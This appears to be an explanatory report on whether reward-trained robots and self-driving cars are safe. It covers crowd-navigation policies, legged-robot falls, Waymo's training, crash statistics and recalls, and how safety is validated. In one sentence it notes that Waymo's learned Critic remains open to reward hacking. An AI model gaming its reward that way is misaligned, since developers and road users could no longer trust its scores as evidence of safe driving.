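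With up to four robots, the new policy was slightly slower than the old one. With six to ten, it succeeded in more than 95% of 500 random tests, while the old policy's success rate fell below 80%, mostly because robots got stuck. In ten tests with 40 robots each, 4 of the 400 robots collided and one got stuck. The robots in each test all ran the same policy, so these results are only weak evidence of how it would do among people. Everett and colleagues also ran it on a real robot, which reached a goal about six metres away among six pedestrians, but they don't report a success rate.

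The reward function used small penalties. It gave 1 point for reaching the goal, subtracted 0.25 for a collision and subtracted up to 0.1 per step for coming within 20 centimetres of someone. If waiting for a gap would reduce the discounted value of the goal by 10%, going at once scores better on average as long as the collision risk is below 8%. Everett and colleagues left tuning these numbers to future work.

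### Denser crowds

The largest of those 500-case tests put ten robots in a square 12 metres wide, or about 0.07 robots per square metre. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) list ten earlier learned methods, most of them tested at 0.1 to 0.4 people per square metre. They estimate that a hospital corridor can reach 2 people per square metre during a shift change.

They argue that learned policies fail in such crowds partly because inputs that were always empty in training now contain data. Their policy receives a fixed number of the nearest people, in order of distance, plus a few summary figures for the whole crowd. They trained it with 11 to 16 simulated pedestrians in a square 3 metres wide and tested it with up to 21. The policy reached the goal in more than 99% of runs, and in 86% it did so without a collision. ORCA was safe but often froze, and other learned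 methods had collision-free rates more than 60 percentage points lower than the policy's.

A robot that touches somebody on one trip in seven is not ready for a hospital, although some contact may be unavoidable at a density of 2.3 people per square metre. The reward may contribute to these contacts, because its personal-space term has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which lets the robot regain most of the points it lost for coming close once it moves away.

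### Are simulated pedestrians realistic enough?

In *HiCrowd*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested five methods on 500 episodes built from recordings of real pedestrians. In one version, ORCA controlled the pedestrians, so they reacted to the robot. In the other, the pedestrians followed their recorded paths and ignored it. Coming within half a metre of a pedestrian counted as a collision. Two of the methods, SARL and CrowdAttn, control the robot directly with policies trained by reinforcement learning.

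| Method | Collisions, people react | Collisions, people ignore the robot | Ran out of time, people ignore the robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HiCrowd | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| MPC alone | 0% | 9% | 15% |
| CrowdAttn | 0% | 44% | 1% |
| ORCA | 0% | 26% | 13% |
| SARL | 0% | 71% | 5% |

When simulated pedestrians react to the robot, every method looks perfectly safe, but SARL collides in 71% of episodes when they stop making room. CrowdAttn also does worse, though this may be partly because Zhu and colleagues had to convert its commands for a robot that can't move sideways. Real people fall between the two kinds of simulated pedestrian, since they usually avoid a robot they have seen but may overlook a small one. A collision rate from simulated pedestrians who always cooperate is therefore nearly worthless as evidence of safety. Testing with both kinds at least gives a range of collision rates.

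In HiCrowd, the robot follows people who are already going its way, so that it doesn't rely on strangers to step aside. A policy trained with reinforcement learning picks a point to follow, and model predictive control (MPC) steers towards it while keeping clear of everyone nearby. Besides points for progress, the policy earns up to 1 point per step for moving with a group. At a distance of one metre, it earns 0.37 if the robot matches the group's speed and direction, and 0.14 if the speed matches but the direction is 15 degrees off. This reward is highest when the robot is right behind someone, so only MPC keeps it from following too closely.

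The robot then crossed a crowded science museum 20 times, often among about ten people, without colliding or freezing. But it moved only while a supervisor held its handle, which was required for the experiment to be permitted. Visitors may well have made room for the supervisor rather than the robot. Even a robot that collided on one crossing in ten would have a 12% chance of completing 20 without a collision.

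### Contact and comfort

A robot can avoid contact and still make people feel unsafe. In a pilot study for *Look Further* (2026), a hidden operator drove a delivery robot towards ten people in a corridor. People felt less safe when the robot waited until it was only 2 or 4 metres away to swerve. They preferred it to move aside earlier, but they found 6 metres uncomfortably close, and some found a move at 10 metres confusing. Some were anxious even when the robot kept to one side at a steady speed, because they couldn't tell whether it would suddenly change position.

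These distances are much larger than collision avoidance requires. At 1 m/s, a robot that brakes at 1 m/s² stops in half a metre. CADRL's penalty for closeness begins at 20 centimetres, so it does not train the policy to move aside at 6 metres. On their real robot, Chen and colleagues added a comfort zone to each person's estimated size, which helps the robot keep its distance but does not necessarily make it move aside sooner.

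Few studies have asked people to rate robots trained by reinforcement learning, and those are small. In *RLSLM* (2025), thirty students and staff wore a headset to meet virtual characters and rated their own comfort from 1 to 5. One controller used reinforcement learning and two followed fixed rules. The controller had a large effect on the ratings, so people do notice differences in how a character moves around them, though participants faced no risk of injury in virtual reality. In a blind test with ten groups for *Learning to Tune Like an Expert* (2025), a method based on experts' settings beat one based on reinforcement learning on all five measures, including how safe pedestrians felt.

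Other studies show how to measure comfort but don't establish how learned policies would score. In *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026), ten young male students walked towards a robot in a corridor 3.2 metres wide and rated its smoothness, distance and speed. A formula based on repelling forces, rather than a learned policy, controlled the robot. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), with 32 participants, found that comfort ratings varied a lot between people when the robot was slow and less when it was faster. Small trials at low speed may therefore miss real differences. A sample of ten young men also doesn't represent children, wheelchair users or people who don't see the robot coming.

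### A fast policy and a careful one

Running robots have less time to avoid people than slower ones do. In *Agile But Safe*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a 12 kg four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, to run among obstacles at up to 3.1 m/s. Earlier legged robots that avoided obstacles mostly stayed below 1 m/s.

They first used PPO to train an agile policy that runs to a goal as fast as it can and loses 100 points for a collision. They then recorded 200,000 simulated runs and trained a second network to predict when this policy would fail. The network's score V follows this rule, where s′ is the next state:

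V(s) = max(ζ(s), min(l(s), V(s′)))

Here ζ is 1 in a collision and −1 otherwise, and l is negative within half a metre of the goal and positive further away. Suppose the robot is 1.5 metres from the goal, where l = 0.8. If it hits a pillar in the next step, V(s′) = 1 and V(s) = max(−1, min(0.8, 1)) = 0.8. If it instead reaches the goal safely and ends with a score of −0.5, V(s) = −0.5. A positive score therefore means that the agile policy will collide or fail to arrive. The score hardly shrinks with distance, unlike a more heavily discounted penalty, because He and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.999999.

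When V rises to −0.05 or above, a recovery policy takes over. The robot searches for forward, sideways and turning speeds that would bring V back below the threshold while still moving the robot towards the goal. The recovery policy, which He and colleagues trained to change speed as quickly as possible, carries out these speed commands. Once V is low enough, the agile policy resumes.

These are the simulated results on courses with eight obstacles, averaged over three training runs:

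| Controller | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average speed in successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agile policy with recovery policy | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| Agile policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Agile policy alone, trained with less reward for speed | 83.2% | 15.5% | 1.3% | 2.04 m/s |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |

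The switch removed about three-quarters of the collisions. Slower movement doesn't fully explain the drop, because the more cautious agile policy ran at nearly the same average speed as the robot with the switch but collided almost three times as often. The switch hardly raised the share of runs that reached the goal, because it mostly turned crashes into runs where the robot got stuck, which is preferable near people.

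The real robot reached its goal in at least nine of ten runs at each of three sites: a dim corridor, a furnished hall and a playground. Its only collision in the corridor was with an object that the vision network had missed. He and colleagues also show the robot dodging a pushchair, a walking person and a swinging leg, but they don't report how often it failed to dodge them.

Switching policies isn't proven to keep the robot safe. V describes what the agile policy would do from a given speed, but the robot may be unable to reach a safer speed in time, like the drone that can't brake hard enough. The network also learned only from stationary obstacles, and He and colleagues warn that the robot may collide with anything that moves faster than the recovery policy can. The network's view covers only the 90 degrees in front of the robot, so it can't detect a child running in from the side.

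Later work addresses some of these limits. The policy that Xu and colleagues ran on a four-legged robot in 2026 receives the position, velocity and size of each moving obstacle, so it can react to where a person is heading.

### Staying upright

The recovery policy in *Agile But Safe* prevents collisions. It does not get the robot up after a fall, and keeping a legged robot on its feet is a separate problem. A simple pendulum model shows how little time there is. If a push gives the robot a speed v and its centre of mass is at height h, it can come to rest only if it supports itself at this distance in the direction of the push:

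d = v√(h/g)

If a humanoid's centre of mass is 0.7 metres above the ground and a push moves it at 0.3 m/s, d is 8 centimetres. That may still be under its foot, so the ankles can correct the lean. At 1 m/s, d is 27 centimetres and the robot has to take a step. If it does nothing, the distance doubles about every 0.19 seconds.

Designers can teach a robot to stay upright by disturbing it in training and penalising any lean. In He and colleagues' reward, a 10-degree lean subtracts 0.6 points per step and a 30-degree lean subtracts 5, while running at 3.1 m/s adds about 7. They also applied random forces to the joints during training. Without these, the real robot hit its head on the ground while running. They trained the recovery policy from starting speeds of up to 5.5 m/s and body tilts of up to 30 degrees.

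The finished robot withstood a kick while it was standing and a hit from a ball while it was running. It also walked on icy snow and carried a 12 kg load. These were demonstrations rather than repeated trials, so they don't show how often the robot falls. The collision figures don't show this either, because they count any contact of the body, thighs or calves and so probably combine falls with other collisions. For humanoids, Mestres and colleagues trained against falling more directly, with limits on height, tilt and foot pressure.

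### Falling safely

Some pushes are too strong for a robot to regain its balance by stepping. If the same humanoid topples like a rigid pole 1.3 metres tall, its head hits the ground at about 6 m/s and the fall releases about 240 joules. If it first folds its legs and lowers its centre of mass by half, its motors absorb half of that energy before it tips over.

A penalty for falling isn't enough to teach a policy to fall safely. If the training run ends as soon as the robot tips too far, the robot loses the same number of points however it lands. The run has to continue until the robot lies still, with a penalty for the force on each part and a higher one for the head and sensors. *Agile But Safe* takes a small step in this direction by allowing the recovery policy, but not the agile policy, to put the robot's knees on the ground to brake harder.

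To protect people nearby, the robot must also detect where they are. The recovery policy of He and colleagues receives only the robot's own motion and the speed command, so it could not steer a fall away from someone. An emergency stop that cuts the power brings a slow wheeled robot to rest, but it makes a humanoid collapse, and the robot may land on the person who pressed the button. None of the experiments with legged robots described above measured the force of a fall or the danger to a bystander, so they don't show that these robots can fall safely near people.

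## Is reward-trained driving already on public roads, and what is its safety record?

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says it uses reinforcement learning to train its driving software. Its cars carry passengers without a driver in 15 US metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. So reward-trained driving is already on public roads, at least in part, though nobody outside the company can tell how large that part is.

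### Waymo's two training loops

Waymo's December 2025 article *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes three systems that come from one large network, the Waymo Foundation Model. The Driver plans the car's path, the Simulator generates traffic for the Driver to practise in, and the Critic evaluates how well the Driver drove.

The foundation model has a fast part that combines camera, lidar and radar readings, and a slower vision-language model for unusual scenes. In Waymo's example of a burning vehicle, the slower part can prompt the car to turn round even if the lane is free. The model also produces an explicit list of objects and a road layout, which Waymo uses to check paths and to score them in training. To calculate the clearance to a cyclist, for example, a program needs the cyclist's position.

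The inner loop is reinforcement learning in the Simulator, with the Critic supplying feedback. Unlike the Tartu table of points, the Critic is a trained model, so it can probably recognise bad driving that is hard to put into a formula. But it is still open to reward hacking, and a mistake inside a large network is harder to find than a loophole in a table. Waymo hasn't published the scoring or the training algorithm.

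The outer loop starts from real driving:

1. The Critic searches the records of driverless trips for poor driving.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives for those moments and adds them to the Driver's training data.
3. The Simulator tests the changed Driver, and the Critic checks that the problem has gone.
4. Waymo releases the new version once its safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

The second step sounds closer to imitation than to training by reward. Waymo also says it used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers. It doesn't say whether its cars use anything like BC-SAC, its researchers' method for combining imitation and reward.

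Waymo first trains large teacher models, then trains smaller student models to reproduce their behaviour quickly enough to run in a moving car. Unlike a privileged teacher, which has better information than its student, a Waymo teacher is a larger model. Waymo doesn't say whether it applies reward training to the teachers, the students or both.

A separate onboard layer then checks each path the Driver proposes. It has the same purpose as the safety filters described earlier, but Waymo hasn't published the layer's rules, how often it rejects a path or what the car does instead. If it often rejects dangerous paths, the learned Driver on its own is less safe than the cars' crash record suggests.

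### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, Waymo announced a new simulator, the Waymo World Model. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes and was trained on a huge collection of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar readings as well as camera images. In the simulator, engineers can change the car's own actions, rearrange the road, signals and other road users, or set the weather and time of day by describing them in words.

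The first kind of control can be used to test "what if" questions, such as whether a car that gave way could safely have gone first. Gaussian splatting, which Li and colleagues used for their scanned car parks, is less suited to such questions because its images break down when the car strays far from the recorded route. The World Model generates views the cameras never recorded. It can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulated drive and create events that Waymo's fleet has never encountered, including a tornado and an elephant on the road.

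The announcement describes rehearsing rare events and setting a stricter safety benchmark, but it doesn't mention reinforcement learning. The inner loop needs a simulator, so Waymo may well use the World Model there too. The computation required could be an obstacle, as it is for other simulators that generate images. Waymo mentions a more efficient version for long scenes but doesn't give its speed.

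Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* quotes two sceptics. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that no simulator can anticipate every hazard, and says of synthetic training data, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, expects that using simulated data both to build world models and to validate them will cause deaths. She also says companies do too little testing.

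Koopman's question is especially relevant to Waymo because its Driver, Simulator and Critic share a foundation model. If that model doesn't recognise some arrangement of cones as a closed lane, the Simulator may draw the scene wrongly and the Critic may flag no problem. Real driving can expose the error, but only if something other than the Critic detects it.

Waymo replied to Axios with its crash record, which is evidence about the whole system but little evidence of how realistic a simulated tornado is. Waabi, which also trains in a generated world, answered more directly with a "realism score" of 99.7% for how closely its vehicle's driving in simulation matches its driving in reality. The score is useful for ordinary traffic, but the test needs a real drive for comparison, so it can't cover the events companies most want to simulate.

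### Training by reward and testing in simulation

News about carmakers' simulators often concerns testing, where nothing learns from a reward. For example, the Associated Press article *How General Motors is simulating its way to autonomous driving* (2026) describes volunteers sitting in a real car surrounded by a simulated road while researchers measure their eye movements, heart stress and sweating. GM wants to know how people respond to its driver-assistance systems, including a version planned for 2028 that will let drivers look away from the road. These experiments don't indicate whether GM also trains its software by reward.

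Xiaomi and Nvidia do describe reward training, for DriveZero and Alpamayo, but neither has a public crash record that could stand beside Waymo's.

### Waymo's crash record

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that they had 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It calculates a 95% reduction in crashes with a serious or fatal injury, with about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo counts every crash, whoever was at fault.

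The reduction varies a great deal by type of crash. These are the numbers of injury crashes:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 |
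| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total. Outside researchers who studied an earlier period found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often, so another driver probably hit the Waymo in most of its rear-end crashes. Defensive driving can't always prevent a crash when the driver behind isn't looking.

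Waymo calculates the human rate from police crash reports and mileage in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It then adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes that set off an airbag, where the reduction is also 82%.

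Waymo's percentage reductions for single cities depend heavily on how often human drivers crash there. It reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles, but its own rates are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86. The human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, which accounts for most of the difference.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers has several gaps. It can't adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates rise late at night, and Waymo's cities have little snow. It pools all software versions, so a recent version could be worse than the average. Waymo also says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers in old cars. The age of the cars seems to explain little. Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, in which its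 cars had 92% fewer injury claims than vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent models.

### An outside count

IIHS, the road-safety institute, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The three researchers took 1,692 records from 2021 to 2024 from the crash reports that robotaxi companies must send to NHTSA, and narrowed them to 736 real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. At least two of the three had to agree, or all three discussed the case. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard.

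Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that injury crashes were 81% lower, which nearly matches Waymo's own figure. The agreement is reassuring because the two methods correct for unreported crashes in opposite ways. Waymo adds the missing human crashes, while Teoh and colleagues remove the robotaxi crashes that a person wouldn't have reported.

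The count still depends on Waymo's own mileage figures and crash descriptions, and the judgements are subjective. The results also varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

No such comparison is possible for other robotaxi companies, because they have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues found 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but crashes per mile can't be calculated from those counts alone. IIHS wants better national data before the fleets grow much larger, since reading every report by hand won't remain practical.

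There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause and are involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets. Both comparisons exclude freeways, so the evidence doesn't apply there.

### Closed lanes, floods and school buses

The most serious failures of 2026 happened on freeways. According to The Washington Times (2026), Waymo cars in the Phoenix area drove past closure signs into construction zones six times in April, and on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that Waymo paused freeway driving in May and was resuming it by late July. Between the pause and the restart, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and, from 16 June, released a software update meant to make the cars detect and avoid closed construction zones, according to the recall notice *Software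 may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In another case, a Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, calling their freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driving on freeways everywhere.

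Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer directing traffic before something briefly blocked the officer from view. The table also includes two earlier recalls, documented in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

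| Recall | What the cars did | Waymo's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its lights still flashed | Software update |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | Tighter weather limits and new maps, as a stopgap |
| June 2026 | Entered closed freeway construction zones at speed | Software update |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | No freeway driving; still working on a fix |
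| November 2026 | Did not respond properly to officers directing traffic | Software update, complete by 6 November |

The school-bus update may have failed as well. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 because Waymo's cars were still passing stopped buses, and most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating a January crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

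Waymo says the closed-lane incidents led to no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in crash statistics, even ones that included freeways. By that measure, a car that drives at speed through a work zone is safe if nobody is in its path, though the same behaviour could kill a road worker.

These failures are also relevant to the dispute about simulation, because they involved traffic cones and school buses, which are common, unlike tornadoes and elephants. Waymo says it releases a new version only after simulated tests and a safety review, so the June update presumably passed both, yet cars were entering closed lanes again by the autumn. The circumstances may have differed from those in the spring, but this still seems to support Cummings's view that developers need more testing outside the simulator.

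### How much is due to reward?

The causes Waymo gives for its June recall do not establish whether the reward contributed to the freeway failures. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its vehicles wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first fault could come from a reward that weighted two penalties badly, but it could also come from a hand-written priority or a checking layer that rejected the safer path. The second could be a perception fault, which changing the driving reward would not necessarily repair.

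The good record is just as hard to attribute to reward training. Waymo's cars also have lidar, radar, cameras, detailed maps and the onboard check. Waymo says it has been able to expand safely partly because remote staff give a car extra information when it meets something confusing. The company also decides where and when the cars drive. After the flooding incidents, it tightened the weather limits and updated the maps. Such changes can lower the crash rate without changing what any policy has learned. The cars also never drink or fall asleep, which is an advantage regardless of how they were trained.

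To isolate the effect of reward training, a company would have to run two versions of the same system, one with it and one without. Waymo has published no such comparison, and no other company appears to have done so for driverless cars on public roads. If removing the reward training raised the injury-crash rate by a quarter, from 0.67 to 0.84 per million miles, each version would have to drive about 410 million miles to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Waymo (2026) reports that its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so the experiment would occupy the whole fleet for about four years. If the rate doubled, about four months would be enough.

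Waymo would have good reason to refuse, since it would be carrying passengers in a version it expects to be worse. It could instead make the comparison in its own simulator without endangering anyone, as Nvidia did when it reported the gain from reward training for Alpamayo 2 Edge. The result would be only as reliable as the simulator, but it would at least show whether reward training changes how the Driver handles cones.

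## How can such a policy be shown to be safe enough?

The most direct evidence is a count of crashes over a known distance. But serious crashes are so rare that even a policy worse than a human driver can go a long time without one.

### What a clean record proves

If a policy crashes λ times per kilometre on average, its chance of driving n kilometres without a crash is e^(−λn). At λ = 3/n that chance is about 5%, and it is smaller at any higher rate. After n kilometres without a crash, the 95% upper limit on the crash rate is therefore about 3/n.

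Showing that a policy matches the US human rate of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km takes about 2.5 million km of driving without a crash. If the policy crashes once, the required distance rises to 3.9 million km, and if it crashes twice, to 5.2 million km.

Even a good policy will often fail this test. A policy as safe as the average human driver has a 5% chance of completing 2.5 million km without a crash, and one twice as safe has a 22% chance. To have an 80% chance of passing, a policy must be about 13 times as safe as the average driver.

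The required distance also depends on what counts as a crash. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) cites an older estimate of only 725,000 miles (about 1.2 million km), even at a stricter confidence level of 99%. That estimate is based on one crash every 160,000 miles, about three times the rate given above.

Deaths are much rarer. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2025, so a policy would need to drive about 272 million miles (438 million km) without a death. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the distance to 294 million miles. The full-year figure is probably the better guide, because the rate for the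 first half of 2025 was also below that year's average.

Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026, almost exactly the first of these distances. That distance would be enough only if nobody had died in a crash involving one of them. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, so it isn't the right standard for cars that drive mostly on city streets.

The same reasoning applies to small experiments. If a machine fails with probability p, its chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the results leave plausible:

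| Test | Successes | Failure rate could still be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Racing drone among obstacles, Sun and colleagues | 9 of 9 | 28% |
| Drone and one slow obstacle, Zhang and colleagues | 10 of 10 | 26% |
| Robot in a science museum, Zhu and colleagues | 20 of 20 | 14% |
| Outdoor flights past pillars, Dutta and colleagues | 24 of 24 | 12% |
| Drone and thrown balls, Mandaokar and Rinner | 39 of 39 | 7% |
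| Simulated flights without a collision, Liu and colleagues | 300 of 300 | 1% |

Showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 successes in a row. This figure assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Ten flights on one course on one afternoon share the same light and wind, so they provide less information than ten flights in different places.

### Why retraining weakens the evidence

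The 3/n rule assumes that the policy stays the same. Retraining can change weights throughout a network, so a policy retrained to handle traffic cones may also behave differently beside cyclists. Strictly speaking, the count starts again with each new version. The old record keeps some value because the sensors, training method and much of the behaviour carry over, but that value is hard to quantify.

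A large fleet can quickly collect some of the evidence again for a new version. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, so a new version running on the whole fleet would cover 2.5 million km in under three days. Covering the distance needed to assess the death rate would take 68 weeks, and Waymo would probably have replaced the version by then. A developer with ten test cars that each drive 100,000 km a year would need two and a half years to cover even the 2.5 million km.

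Driving a new version on public roads also exposes people to its faults before anyone knows how many there are. Developers therefore need tests they can repeat before each release.

### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

A scenario test puts the policy into a chosen conflict instead of waiting for one to happen. In Waymo's collision avoidance testing, another road user always causes the conflict. Engineers stage many of these conflicts on a closed track and record the sensor data. They then change the other road user's position or speed in simulation to make the conflict more urgent. They create the most dangerous scenes entirely in simulation.

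A policy can be safe enough without avoiding every collision. Waymo's benchmark is NIEON, a model of a sober driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. The model's reaction time comes from recordings of real drivers and gets shorter when the danger develops faster. Kusano and colleagues simulate this driver braking, swerving left and swerving right, then count only the best outcome. This makes NIEON a demanding standard, because a real driver has to choose a manoeuvre without knowing the result.

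The tests for San Francisco and Phoenix used more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups. Within each group, the software had to do at least as well as NIEON on both collisions and serious-injury events, so good results with cars couldn't offset bad results with cyclists. Waymo also set a faster reaction time for NIEON in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists. Kusano and colleagues report that the software passed, but they give no collision counts for the software or NIEON.

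The scenarios don't cover everything. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions, based on moments in road testing when a safety driver had taken over, and found that 106 (25%) had no equivalent in the test set. Many involved cars leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Waymo added scenarios for these, but other gaps presumably remain. The tests also leave out sensor failures and any later crash that the evasive manoeuvre might cause.

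Waymo repeats the tests on new software releases, and the simulations take hours instead of the months or years that track tests would need. The results can be difficult to interpret. In one case, the older version had braked lightly and passed close to crossing pedestrians, while the new one braked earlier and harder but had more simulated collisions. Waymo accepted the new version because it still met the standard and seemed more cautious. That may have been right, but the decision depended on engineers' judgement as well as the score.

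In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) simulated 16 conflicts from reconstructed fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the crashes and NIEON prevented 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The injury results are more convincing. Waymo's software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON, and had the lower risk in all 16 cases. However, Kusano and colleagues had already cited the 84% figure in 2022, so the result probably describes software that Waymo has since replaced.

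### A reference driver with human limits

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a successor to NIEON based on joint research with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react, while ReD also chooses a manoeuvre and revises it as the situation develops. According to Waymo, ReD can represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict, which would make it useful for testing defensive driving.

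Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe the research model. At each time step, the simulated driver goes through four stages:

1. It estimates the other vehicle's distance and speed from how large the vehicle looks and how quickly it appears to grow. It can't perceive very slow growth.
2. It imagines many paths that the vehicle could take. It favours paths that obey traffic norms, but less so once the vehicle has broken one.
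3. It checks how badly its present plan fits its preferences, such as avoiding collisions, staying in lane and not braking harshly. It adds the result, called surprise, to a running total.
4. If the total reaches a threshold, it compares a limited number of new plans and picks the best. Otherwise it continues with the old plan.

In one example, both cars drive at 15 m/s and the car in front brakes hard. The simulated driver needs 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 seconds to move its foot. Its car travels 21 metres before it starts to slow down.

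The researchers set the model's parameters by hand to match human behaviour in two kinds of conflict, then tested it on a third, in which a car fails to give way at an intersection. When an oncoming car drifted into the driver's lane at a medium angle, most people in a driving simulator crashed, and so did the model, in 82% of runs. Letting it evaluate ten times as many plans lowered its crash rate to 52%.

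Such realism is useful in a benchmark, but it can also make the benchmark too lenient. A policy that crashed in 80% of these runs would count as better than the reference driver, even though results from the model with more planning capacity show that many of the crashes were avoidable. Waymo describes ReD as careful and competent, so Waymo may use a stricter version than the research model.

Waymo also says ReD doesn't rely on hand-coded rules and could run on thousands of scenarios. In the research model, Schumann and colleagues chose the relevant traffic norms separately for each type of conflict. They consider a general version feasible but did not build one for the study. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can test how well the model works elsewhere.

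### Traffic that learns to cause crashes

Waymo doesn't weight its test scenarios by how often they occur, so the tests can't give a crash rate. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) estimates a crash rate by training the traffic around the car while keeping the driving policy under test fixed.

Most of the time, the surrounding cars behave like the human drivers in recorded data. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. This produces far more crashes than normal traffic would, so each crash has to count for less:

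crash rate = average of (1 if the car crashes, otherwise 0) × P/q

Here P is the probability of the traffic's whole sequence of moves in normal driving, and q is its probability in the test. If real drivers would cut in at a given moment once in 10,000 times and the test traffic does so once in ten, a crash after the cut-in counts as 0.001 of a crash. Without this correction, the policy would look far more dangerous than it is. In one simulated motorway test, the car crashed in about 1 in 300 runs, while the rate in normal traffic was 1 in 6 million.

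"Dense" means that the network learns only from time steps in which a crash is close. Feng and colleagues first trained traffic to cause as many crashes as possible, but ordinary PPO made no progress because hardly any of its data involved danger. When they discarded the 99.3% of time steps in which no crash was close, the same algorithm learned to cause crashes. Gigaflow's advantage filtering discards uneventful data for a similar reason.

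Training the policy that controls the traffic can also bias the estimated crash rate. If that policy collects its own training data, the data concentrate on crashes it can already cause and may miss others. In the experiments, this made the estimate too low. Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by collecting data with a separate policy that stayed fixed during training.

The table shows how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%:

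| Setting | Normal traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car, motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

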